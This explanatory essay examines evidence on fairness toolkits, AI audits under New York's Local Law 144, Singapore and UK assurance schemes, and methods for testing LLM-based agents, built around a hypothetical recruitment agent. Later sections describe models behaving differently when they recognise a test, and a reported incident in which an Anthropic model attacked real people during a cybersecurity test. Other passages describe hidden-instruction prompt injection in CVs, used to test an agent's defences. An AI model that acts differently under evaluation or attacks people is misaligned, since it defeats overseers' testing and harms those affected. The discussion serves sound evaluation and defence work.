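In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) looked for evidence of whether such tools change how systems are built and used. From 243 tools, they excluded those that were unavailable or could not be applied directly, then chose 27 for variety and read 37 publications about them. Most evaluations concerned usability. Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness, meaning whether using a tool causes the change its makers want, and just two of those tried to study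 it, one in a classroom and one in a series of pilot workshops. For seven of the 27 tools, they found no sign of adoption.

In a typical evaluation, a developer works alone with the software and a public dataset, such as US census records from 1994, and talks through each step while a researcher takes notes. The developer is often a student or a colleague of the researcher. This method is good for finding usability problems, such as a confusing menu, but it leaves out the manager who, at work, may not allow an extra week for fairness testing. Many makers also design their tools to fit developers' existing routines, although the tools exist because those routines aren't good enough.

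Berman and colleagues searched in late 2022 and read only public documents, so companies may have better unpublished evidence. The public evidence was still limited when Kuehnert and colleagues published their review in 2025.

A proper test of a toolbox would need many product teams. Suppose a software company has 40 teams and gives a fairness toolbox to 20 of them, chosen at random. All the teams build a hiring model from data with a hidden penalty for career gaps. Of the 20 teams without the toolbox, 12 release a model that still has the penalty, compared with 6 of the 20 teams with it. The toolbox seems to have halved the failures, but if it had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about 11% of the time. The same failure rates would be convincing with 80 teams, but few companies could spare that many.

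Berman and colleagues point out that education researchers run trials even though pupils change schools and teachers go on strike. The US Department of Education has a clearinghouse that judges the quality of these studies, so a head teacher can look up which reading programmes have good evidence behind them, but buyers of AI toolboxes have nothing similar.

Even a better study could overstate a tool's effect if it relied on volunteers. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) notes that people who volunteer to test responsible AI tools tend to care about the subject already, and that earlier studies didn't control for this. The developers who matter most may be those who would never volunteer, and the paper tries to reach them with memorable stories about AI harms.

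### What developers do with fairness software

Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched 11 industry practitioners try to build a fair model for deciding which students should get tutoring, using Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360. They then surveyed 56 people to check how far the findings applied to others.

Some participants deleted sensitive features such as race from the data, which leaves any proxies in place. Some copied example code from the documentation, and others changed the problem until it fitted the toolkit. A developer of the shortlisting tool could easily change the problem too, because many fairness measures require a yes-or-no decision and the tool produces a ranking. Treating the top 40 as "yes" and the rest as "no" makes the software run, but the result no longer shows whether women are clustered at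 places 35 to 40, where a hurried recruiter may never reach them.

In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) compared how 30 practitioners developed a model with and without a toolkit. They found that toolkits could improve or worsen developers' practices, and that the outcome depended heavily on the developers and their organisations. They therefore called for training and for policies on the constraints employers impose, as well as better toolkits.

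Those constraints are largely missing from the toolkits. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), Wong and colleagues examined 27 AI ethics toolkits and found a mismatch between the work they described and the help they offered. In many, developers were expected to involve people outside the technical team but were given mostly technical support for doing so. The toolkits also had little advice on power at work, such as what an engineer should do when a manager says no. The paper cites another review, which found that many of the 77 toolkits it covered came without instructions or training.

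These studies describe the software and working practices of 2022 and 2023. ISO/IEC TS 12791 and AI Verify's decision tree have since given developers more guidance on choosing a fairness measure, but neither gives engineers any control over when a system is released.

### When an official toolkit recommends the wrong method

Some developers followed a governance tool's instructions and still got a bad method. In *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon (2023) reviewed AI governance tools from around the world for the World Privacy Forum. More than 38% of them mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three measures that researchers had found problematic, according to Biometric Update's *WPF calls for NIST and OECD to take over standard setting*.

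Toolkits had begun to offer the four-fifths rule, a US employment test, as an easy, automatic check for discrimination in other settings. A French bank that applied it to loans would get a clear pass or fail result with no basis in French law.

IAPP's *The well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* reports that six of 18 tools used by national governments referred to SHAP, LIME or both. Developers typically use these methods to explain a single decision, so the methods can mislead anyone who wants to know how the whole model behaves.

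The 38% could include both toolkits that recommend SHAP without comment and toolkits that mention it alongside a warning, which are more useful. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) went further than the original finding, claiming that as many as 38% of tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

Governments have fixed some of these problems. Canada revised its impact assessment, and the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance Tools* series has tracked the changes. But AI Verify's software still uses SHAP, and the series found that officials in Chile were unsure how to weigh a bidder's price against the risk that its system would discriminate, which a better formula alone won't solve.

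### What auditors have to work with

An outside auditor should be less easy to overrule than an employee, but needs different tools. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, collected 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 people who carry out audits or build tools for them, mostly in North America. They sorted the tools by the stage of an audit they support, with a little overlap:

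| What the tool helps an auditor do | Number of tools |
| --- | --- |
| Set standards and check a system against them | 184 |
| Measure and explain how a model performs | 116 |
| Find harms worth investigating | 43 |
| Collect data without the company's help | 42 |
| Press for change after the audit | 13 |
| Get controlled access to a company's model or data | 12 |
| Present the results to the public | 2 |

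Of the 184 tools for standards, 75 were statements of principle and the like, while only six helped affected people take part in setting the standards. An auditor of the shortlisting tool would therefore have many checklists to choose from, but almost no tools designed to help explain the results to applicants.

Access was one of the problems interviewees mentioned most often. Companies had built three quarters of the tools for controlled access, so they could decide what an auditor saw. One auditor at a civil society group complained that companies usually let in only people "willing to say nice things" about the technology. Some journalists preferred to study a system's outputs from outside, because inside access had shown them less than they expected. This approach works for a social network that anyone can join, but it is much harder with a hiring tool because outsiders don't see who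 got an interview.

Auditors also work in very different ways. Ojewale and colleagues cite a survey of 152 practitioners in which 62% used existing tools but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit. Two auditors could therefore examine the same shortlisting tool in good faith and produce reports that cannot be compared.

### New York City makes audits compulsory

The main test of compulsory audits is Local Law 144 in New York City, which has applied since 5 July 2023. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes it as one of the first laws anywhere to require an independent bias audit of an algorithm. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), the law allows an employer to use an automated hiring tool only if an auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, a summary of the audit is on the employer's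 website, and candidates have received notice. Fines start at $500.

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, comparing each group with the most successful one. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a result of 0.50 and keep using the tool. However, the published figure might help a rejected applicant who sues for discrimination.

The city's rules provide two ways to calculate the ratio. The auditor uses the share of each group that is selected if the tool selects people, or the share that scores above the median if it scores them. The shortlisting tool does both, and the choice of method could change the result, because the median is a poor guide to selection when only one applicant in ten gets through. Suppose 96 of 200 women and 104 of 200 men score above the median, which gives a ratio of 0.92. If 16 women and 24 men reach the top 40,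 the ratio for selection is 0.67.

The auditor has other choices too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave it to the auditor how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They also allow the audit to leave out certain periods, as long as the summary discloses this. After eight months of use, the provider of the shortlisting tool replaced its language model, and women's results got worse. If the monthly figures before and after the update stayed the same for a full year, the audit could report any of these:

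| Period audited | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight months before the update | 1,520 of 16,000 | 1,680 of 16,000 | 0.90 |
| The whole year | 2,160 of 24,000 | 2,640 of 24,000 | 0.82 |
| Four months after the update | 640 of 8,000 | 960 of 8,000 | 0.67 |

Even an honest audit of the whole year would come out above four fifths. An employer that had its audit done just before the update could publish a result of 0.90 and wouldn't need another audit for a year.

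In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) reviewed audits that employers had published and found problems with the law's metrics, the reliability of the data and the groups the law covers, among other things. They run an audit firm that sells software for complying with the law, so they have a commercial interest, but the gaps are real. The law doesn't cover age or disability, for example.

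### Why a missing audit proves little

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

The study doesn't show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might use one and believe that the law doesn't cover it, or might be ignoring the law. Nobody outside the company can tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

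The shortlisting tool clearly falls under the law if nobody reads 360 of the 400 applications. But an employer whose recruiters glance at every file could argue that the score is one factor among many, even if the recruiters almost always follow it.

The same discretion makes the published results hard to interpret. Nearly all the audits that the students found reported ratios above 0.80. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have stopped using their tools, decided that the law didn't apply to them, or not published their results. The law would have succeeded only in the first case, and readers can't tell from the published audits which explanation is right.

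The city could make a small change and require every large employer to state on its careers page whether it uses an automated hiring tool and, if it hasn't published an audit, why not. This would help a lot, because a false statement would be much easier to punish than silence.

### The official review of enforcement

The New York State Comptroller audited the city department that enforces Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law, and published the results in December 2025. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025 (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). It found enforcement "ineffective", partly because the department mishandled complaints and made mistakes when reviewing companies' compliance (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

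RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found 17. These violations were not proven, but the size of the gap suggests that the department didn't know what to look for.

The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. This is a serious flaw in any system that relies on complaints, because applicants who don't know that software ranked them have no reason to complain about it. An employer that ignores all the rules is therefore less likely to be reported than one that follows half of them.

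The department accepted most of the 13 recommendations, so enforcement may improve. The city has a similar weakness in its own offices. City & State (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to declare which AI tools they use.

New York's experience therefore shows that a law requiring audits can produce very few of them. With so little enforcement, we can't yet learn from New York how audits affect hiring when employers expect someone to check.

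### Who is fit to audit?

New York's rules exclude auditors who helped to develop or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the audited company still chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who insists on using only the four months after the update may lose the contract to one willing to use the whole year. A public body could remove this pressure by assigning auditors from an approved list and charging employers a standard fee, though it would first need a way to decide who belongs on it.

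Singapore now has such a list, but without the assignment. The AI Verify Foundation announced its AI Tester Accreditation Programme in May 2026 and aimed to start it in the third quarter. On 14 October, it named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Accreditation lasts one year and covers specific kinds of testing, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), so buyers have to check that a firm's accreditation covers the testing they need.

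According to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026), applicants for accreditation must demonstrate competence in testing, a track record, the capacity to deliver, and sound finances. These criteria should keep out incompetent firms, but they are weak evidence of independence, because a skilled and profitable tester can still want to please a client. The requirement for a track record may also make it hard for new firms to qualify, and with only five accredited testers, buyers don't yet have much choice.

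In its September 2025 roadmap for AI assurance, the UK government estimated that 524 companies worked in the field, employing about 12,500 people and adding £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent third parties were a fairly small part of this market, and the government admitted that the quality of what they sold was unclear. Some organisations certified assurance skills, but UKAS, the national accreditation body, had accredited none of them.

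The government compared three remedies: registering or certifying individual professionals, certifying processes such as bias audits, and accrediting whole firms. It prioritised individuals because it thought the market wasn't mature enough for the other two. There were too few technical standards to accredit firms against, and certifying a process might suggest that experts agreed on how to do it when they didn't. But UKAS was already running a pilot for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001.

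The drawback of this order is that a register can confirm an auditor is qualified, but the auditor still can't do much without the training data. The roadmap lists what an auditor may need to see, from the model's inputs and outputs to records of how the company changes it, and acknowledges that companies often refuse. For now, it proposes mapping these needs and writing guidelines, which a reluctant company can ignore.

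Progress has been modest. In June 2026, the UK government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, as Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reported. BCS, the computing institute, leads the consortium, and BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists UKAS, the standards body BSI and the Ada Lovelace Institute among the members. In its first year, the consortium is due to produce a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, a skills framework, requirements on access to information, and advice on data standards and building the profession.

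The roadmap also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) listed the fund as active that July but mentioned no awards. Investors and insurers may move faster than the government, and a sales director may find an insurer harder to overrule than an ethicist. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*, some investors now ask for evidence of assurance before they invest, and insurers consider it when deciding what to cover.

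### Do checks just encourage box-ticking?

Critics worry that toolboxes and audits can be harmful as well as useless. A company that has completed 99 process checks may feel it has dealt with ethics and stop looking for problems. Ojewale and colleagues use the term "audit washing" for audits that give false assurance, and warn that internal audits are prone to it. Auditors also tend to assume that the system will be used, so nobody asks whether the employer should have bought it.

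Medicine has better evidence than AI on whether checklists work, and the evidence is mixed. Haynes and colleagues (2009) studied a surgical checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Before operating, for example, the team had to confirm the patient's identity and where the surgeon would cut. The death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Ontario, Canada, later told its hospitals to use such checklists, and Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 of those hospitals. The hospitals reported using the checklist almost every time, but the death rate only fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been chance.

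The first study had no control group, so it may have exaggerated the benefit. Still, the most likely explanation for much of the difference is that the eight hospitals had trained their staff and wanted the checklist to work, while some Ontario hospitals filled in a form because they had to. Employers in New York are in a position more like that of the Ontario hospitals.

Audits have also led companies to fix faults. In 2018, the *Gender Shades* study named three companies, Microsoft, IBM and Face++, whose software for identifying a person's sex from a photograph often failed on darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test. All three companies had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had dropped by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't named, misclassified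 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women.

Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time, so they may have been improving too, from a worse starting point. But the other companies improved so much and so quickly that publicity is a plausible cause.

Another audit found a fault that an ordinary fairness test could have missed. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The software predicted patients' costs, and the health system had spent less on Black patients with the same needs. The researchers worked with the manufacturer to change what the software predicted, which reduced the bias by 84%. The shortlisting tool, which learned from past recruiters' choices, could have the same kind of fault.

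In both cases, outside auditors chose the test, measured what happened to people, and published a number that the company could try to improve. The company could also fix the problem without giving up its product. A self-completed checklist has at most the last of these features. Local Law 144 requires a public number, but it lets employers choose the auditor and decide whether the law covers them.

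Checklists can still help. Ojewale and colleagues spoke to auditors who said that many companies don't know where to start, and a ready-made framework gives them a first step. An engineer who suspects that the tool penalises career breaks will also find it easier to get a week for testing if a form requires the result. The criticism that checklists are box-ticking is most convincing when a company writes the form, fills it in and files it where nobody else can read it. It is much harder to complete a form without learning something if it requires the shortlisting rates of women and men and goes to someone who can delay the release.

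## Do the methods hold for general-purpose models and AI agents?

The shortlisting tool does one job, so its provider can test it for specific things, such as whether it shortlists qualified women as often as qualified men. Suppose the provider rebuilds it as a recruitment agent that runs on a general-purpose model, which another company trained for thousands of tasks. The agent still ranks the 400 applications, but it also answers applicants' emails, books interviews in the recruiters' calendars and sends rejections.

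### What breaks

The company that trained a general-purpose model can't derive requirements from the model's purpose, because the model has many uses. One model may write adverts and summarise court judgments, and nobody can say what its impact ratio for women should be until someone uses it to choose people. The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to uses such as hiring, so the provider of a hiring agent built on the model has to show that the agent is fair, although the provider didn't choose the model's training data and usually can't see it.

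Open-ended answers are also harder to score than a ranking. If an applicant asks whether two years spent caring for a parent will count against her, many replies would be acceptable and even more would be bad. The agent may also answer the same question differently tomorrow.

An agent that acts through other software can also do more damage. A recruiter can catch a wrong score before acting on it, but nobody can recall a rejection email that the agent has sent. Mistakes also add up over several steps. If the agent takes five steps for each applicant and gets each step right 99% of the time, at least one mistake will affect about 20 of the 400 applicants. An applicant could also attack the agent by adding an instruction to their CV, in white text, to rank it first. This is called indirect prompt injection because the instruction is hidden in material that the model reads.

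### Singapore's starter kit

The most detailed public guidance on testing such applications is IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). LLM stands for large language model. The kit is voluntary and has three steps: identify the relevant risks and set thresholds, test for those risks, and assess the results. It covers five risks, which might look like this for the recruitment agent:

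| Risk | Main tests | A question for the recruitment agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Questions inside and outside the application's subject | Does it invent a closing date? |
| Bias in decisions | Compare groups, and change one attribute at a time | Does a career gap lower the score? |
| Undesirable content | See how often, and how easily, harmful content appears | Does it insult an applicant who complains? |
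| Data leakage | Try to extract sensitive data | Does it tell one applicant another's score? |
| Adversarial prompts | Direct attacks and hidden instructions | Does white text in a CV change its rank? |

When the kit tests for undesirable content and data leakage, it also checks whether the application is still helpful, because an agent could otherwise pass by refusing every request.

These are output tests, which check only what the application produces. IMDA also recommends component tests, in which the tester examines one part alone or switches it off to see what changes. An application may give the right answer after retrieving the wrong documents, for example, and an output test would miss this. The recruitment agent's provider could test whether the filter that screens incoming CVs blocks hidden instructions by switching it off and counting how many more of them work.

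IMDA recommends benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method of scoring the answers, for only three of the five risks. It recommends none for bias in decisions, because each use has its own definition of fairness. The provider already knew the kit's two bias tests. IMDA illustrates the choice of measure with hiring, where an employer may care most about not missing deserving candidates or about not letting in underqualified ones. Because a general-purpose model has no single purpose, the kit ties fairness to the particular use.

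It doesn't set a pass mark either. IMDA says no single baseline could suit every application, since making a medical diagnosis requires more accuracy than answering a customer enquiry. Each organisation sets its own threshold, as it does under AI Verify's original framework.

IMDA suggests testing with at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, but an agent that leaks nothing in 50 attempts could still have a true leakage rate of almost 6%. Detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. IMDA estimates roughly 10,000, which would give only a 63% chance of seeing such a failure even once. At a 0.01% failure rate, an employer whose agent sends 100,000 emails a year should expect about ten failures, so it can't rely on testing alone to rule them out.

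### Project Moonshot and the automatic judge

Project Moonshot is the free software that goes with the kit. The AI Verify Foundation released it in 2024 for testing language models and applications built on them. It runs benchmarks and supports red teaming, in which people or programs try different ways to make a system fail. In January 2026, six of the ten benchmarks IMDA recommended were still in development, including all five about Singapore and South-East Asia.

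Marking thousands of free-text answers by hand is impractical, so Moonshot often uses another language model to do it. In the example from the AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, OpenAI's GPT-4o judges whether an application discloses sensitive data, and the software turns the score into a grade from A to E.

IMDA warns that these judges can give different verdicts on the same answer, be biased towards longer answers and share the weaknesses they are supposed to detect. It wants human experts to check a sample of their verdicts. The total number of leaks a judge reports can be nearly right even when some of its verdicts are wrong. Suppose the agent gives 200 answers, of which 10 leak personal data, and the judge misses 20% of the leaks and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless answers. The judge will report about 12 leaks, close to the true 10, but it will miss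 two real leaks and about four of the answers it flags will be harmless.

The software has also lagged behind the guidance. The AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*, which describes Moonshot's ready-made test sets, lists four risks and leaves out bias in decisions. A hiring company that ran only those sets would get a grade without testing for bias in hiring decisions, which matters most to applicants.

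### What the 2025 pilot found

Much of the kit comes from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and its foundation launched in February 2025 to test real products. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes how the pilot matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. Most of the work took place between March and May. Each application had to be in use or about to be, and the testers had to come from outside the organisation and test the application itself, not just the model or the paperwork.

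The foundation had two reasons for testing whole applications. First, the risks that matter depend heavily on the use. A clinic, for example, can tolerate far fewer errors than a customer service desk. Second, connecting a model to an organisation's own data and systems creates more places where something can go wrong. According to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, one finding of the pilot was that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results.

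The pilot shows that outsiders can test such applications in about three months. It is much weaker evidence that testing makes the applications safer, because the participants volunteered and there was no comparison group. The AI Verify Foundation has since replaced the pilot with a continuing scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Testing firms in the scheme must be able to distinguish a test of the model from a test of the application. A provider that buys a test report should check which of the two the report covers.

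### ISO/IEC 42119-8

An international specification, ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, could eventually make such reports comparable. It will cover the quality, including the safety, of systems that generate text in reply to text prompts. ISO says it will contain requirements and guidance on assessing these systems, with methods that include red teaming, and on interpreting and documenting the results. The project began on 12 September 2025. According to DIN, a joint group of the ISO and IEC committees on AI and on software engineering is responsible for it.

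In June 2026, ISO listed it as a newly registered project with a working-group draft, so nobody can yet claim to comply with it. Its title suggests that it would cover only part of the recruitment agent's work. It would apply to the agent's written replies to applicants, but probably wouldn't test whether the agent books the wrong interview or rejects the wrong person.

### COMPL-AI: from the AI Act to a score

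Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) tried to test language models directly against the AI Act in *COMPL-AI Framework*. They started with six ethical principles that the Act takes from the EU's 2019 guidelines. For each principle, they translated the relevant articles into technical requirements and chose existing benchmarks for each requirement. They then ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models, converted every result to a score from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores.

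For non-discrimination, one benchmark measures whether a model's judgement of people's income depends on their sex, and another measures whether its recommendations change with users' protected characteristics. For transparency, the researchers wrote 74 scenarios to test whether a model acknowledges being an AI. GPT-4 Turbo did so in 97% of them and Yi-34B in 36%. This result would be directly useful to the agent's provider because the agent writes to applicants.

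Guldimann and colleagues derived no requirement from human oversight because they concluded that it concerns the whole system and the people around it, and so can't be measured in the model alone. The agent's provider therefore can't get evidence of human oversight from the model's maker and has to test its own recruiters.

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest overall score, 0.84, and two small models, one of them Llama 2-7B, shared the lowest, 0.72. Every model scored at least 0.96 on both privacy and societal well-being, which raises these averages and brings them closer together. Without those two principles, GPT-4 Turbo's average falls to 0.74 and Llama 2-7B's to 0.54. On the discrimination benchmarks, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.50, less than Llama 2-70B, which had a much lower overall score.

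Some of the perfect scores mean very little. All 12 models got full marks for protecting personal data because the test couldn't detect memorised data in any of them, as the researchers acknowledge. They also found no adequate test for explainability, and they stress that the scores can't establish legal compliance without standards that set the required results.

They did conclude that none of the models complied with the Act, mainly because their makers disclosed too little about the training process and data. In their view, nobody could then have built a compliant high-risk system on any of those models. The scores are also out of date, since the newest models in the study came out in the first half of 2024, but anyone can run the software on a newer model.

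### Do benchmarks measure what they claim to?

COMPL-AI can only be as good as the benchmarks it borrows. It assesses interpretability, which the Act links to people's ability to understand a system's output, by measuring whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. This is useful, but a recruiter could use a perfectly calibrated model and still not know why it ranked one applicant below another.

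This is the problem of construct validity, and it is widespread. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined what they measured, which tasks they used and how they scored the answers. Only about 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models, so readers often couldn't tell a real difference from chance.

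A benchmark score can also depend on skills the benchmark wasn't designed to test. If a puzzle requires the answer in a complicated format, a model that solves it but gets the format wrong looks worse at reasoning than it is. Overestimating a model's abilities is more dangerous for buyers. A high score on multiple-choice medical questions doesn't show that a model can treat patients, just as a high score on an employment law exam wouldn't show that the recruitment agent treats applicants lawfully.

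Bean and colleagues recommend that makers of benchmarks define what they want to measure and justify each task as a sample of it. IMDA gives similar advice to application builders, whose job is easier because they know what their application is for. The agent's provider can take 200 real emails from last year's applicants, remove the names and have experienced recruiters write down what an acceptable reply must contain. This test is much closer to the agent's actual work than a public ranking is.

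### When a model recognises the test

Even a valid test can mislead if a system behaves differently when it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the US company Anthropic. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

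A model can consider whether it is being tested without letting that affect what it does. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases in which awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, another recent model. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

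A pass can be much weaker evidence if the model identifies the situations as possible tests. A tester might put the recruitment agent through 200 situations in which it could misuse applicants' data and find that it never does. Normally the tester could then say with 95% confidence that the agent misuses data in less than about 1.5% of such situations. But if the model identified 96% of them as possible tests, only eight show how it behaves when it doesn't. At the same confidence level, no failures in eight is compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. This is the worst case, because it treats the other 192 results as worthless. The model may well behave the same either way, but the pass doesn't show whether it does.

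A failed test is still strong evidence of a fault. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which an earlier Anthropic model tried to attack real people during one of the Institute's cybersecurity tests. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model reasons that the setting is simulated.

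The problem is probably smaller for the agent's ranking than for its other work. A tester can send old applications through the normal system in the normal format, and can submit the two versions of a CV on different days, so the model has few clues that it is being tested. An invented scenario about a corrupt manager who wants an applicant's medical records is much easier to recognise as a test. For scenarios like that, the tester could run one version with obvious signs of a test and another with as few as possible, then report both failure rates. If the rates differ, the tester shouldn't treat the lower one as the result.

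### What the interim rules let an assessor check

Formal standards for general-purpose models and agents are still missing, so governments have published interim instruments. One is the EU's voluntary code of practice for providers of general-purpose models, dated 10 July 2025. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) lists the code's three chapters as transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last chapter applies only to models that could pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones.

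Parts of the code are easy to check. An assessor can see whether a provider has completed the required documentation about its model, or test whether its web crawler obeys sites that refuse automated copying. Other parts are harder, such as the commitment that requires providers to allocate four kinds of responsibility for risk, give the people responsible appropriate resources, and promote a "healthy risk culture". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret this commitment, appeared 15 months after the code. It has a detailed checklist for the responsibilities but only priorities for resources and risk culture.

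Singapore published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026 and, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*, added case studies in May. The framework holds humans ultimately accountable for what agents do, and recommends limiting agents' access to tools and data and deciding in advance which actions need a person's approval. NIST's initiative on agent standards, which began a month after the framework was published, covers security, identity and ways for agents to work together. It started as a programme of research and consultation, so at first it gave assessors nothing to test against.

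| Provision | Can an assessor test it? |
| --- | --- |
| EU code: allocate responsibility for risk | Yes, by a process check of names and duties |
| EU code: provide appropriate resources | Partly, since budgets are visible but "appropriate" is a judgement |
| EU code: promote a healthy risk culture | Hardly, except through interviews and surveys |
| Singapore: limit an agent's tools and data | Yes, by trying actions that should be impossible |
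| Singapore: require human approval for important actions | Yes for the approval step, but checking its quality needs planted errors |
| NIST: agent security and identity | Only once there are agreed requirements |

Limits on what an agent can do are the most promising of these, because ordinary software can enforce them. The employer could let the recruitment agent draft rejections but give it no permission to send them. A tester would then try to make it send one, using hidden instructions in CVs and fake orders from managers, and the email system should block every attempt. It wouldn't matter if the model recognised the test, because the block doesn't depend on the model. But this only protects applicants if a recruiter properly reviews the rejections before approving them. A recruiter could approve 360 drafts with one click without anyone having read the applications, even though the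 agent had stayed within its permissions.
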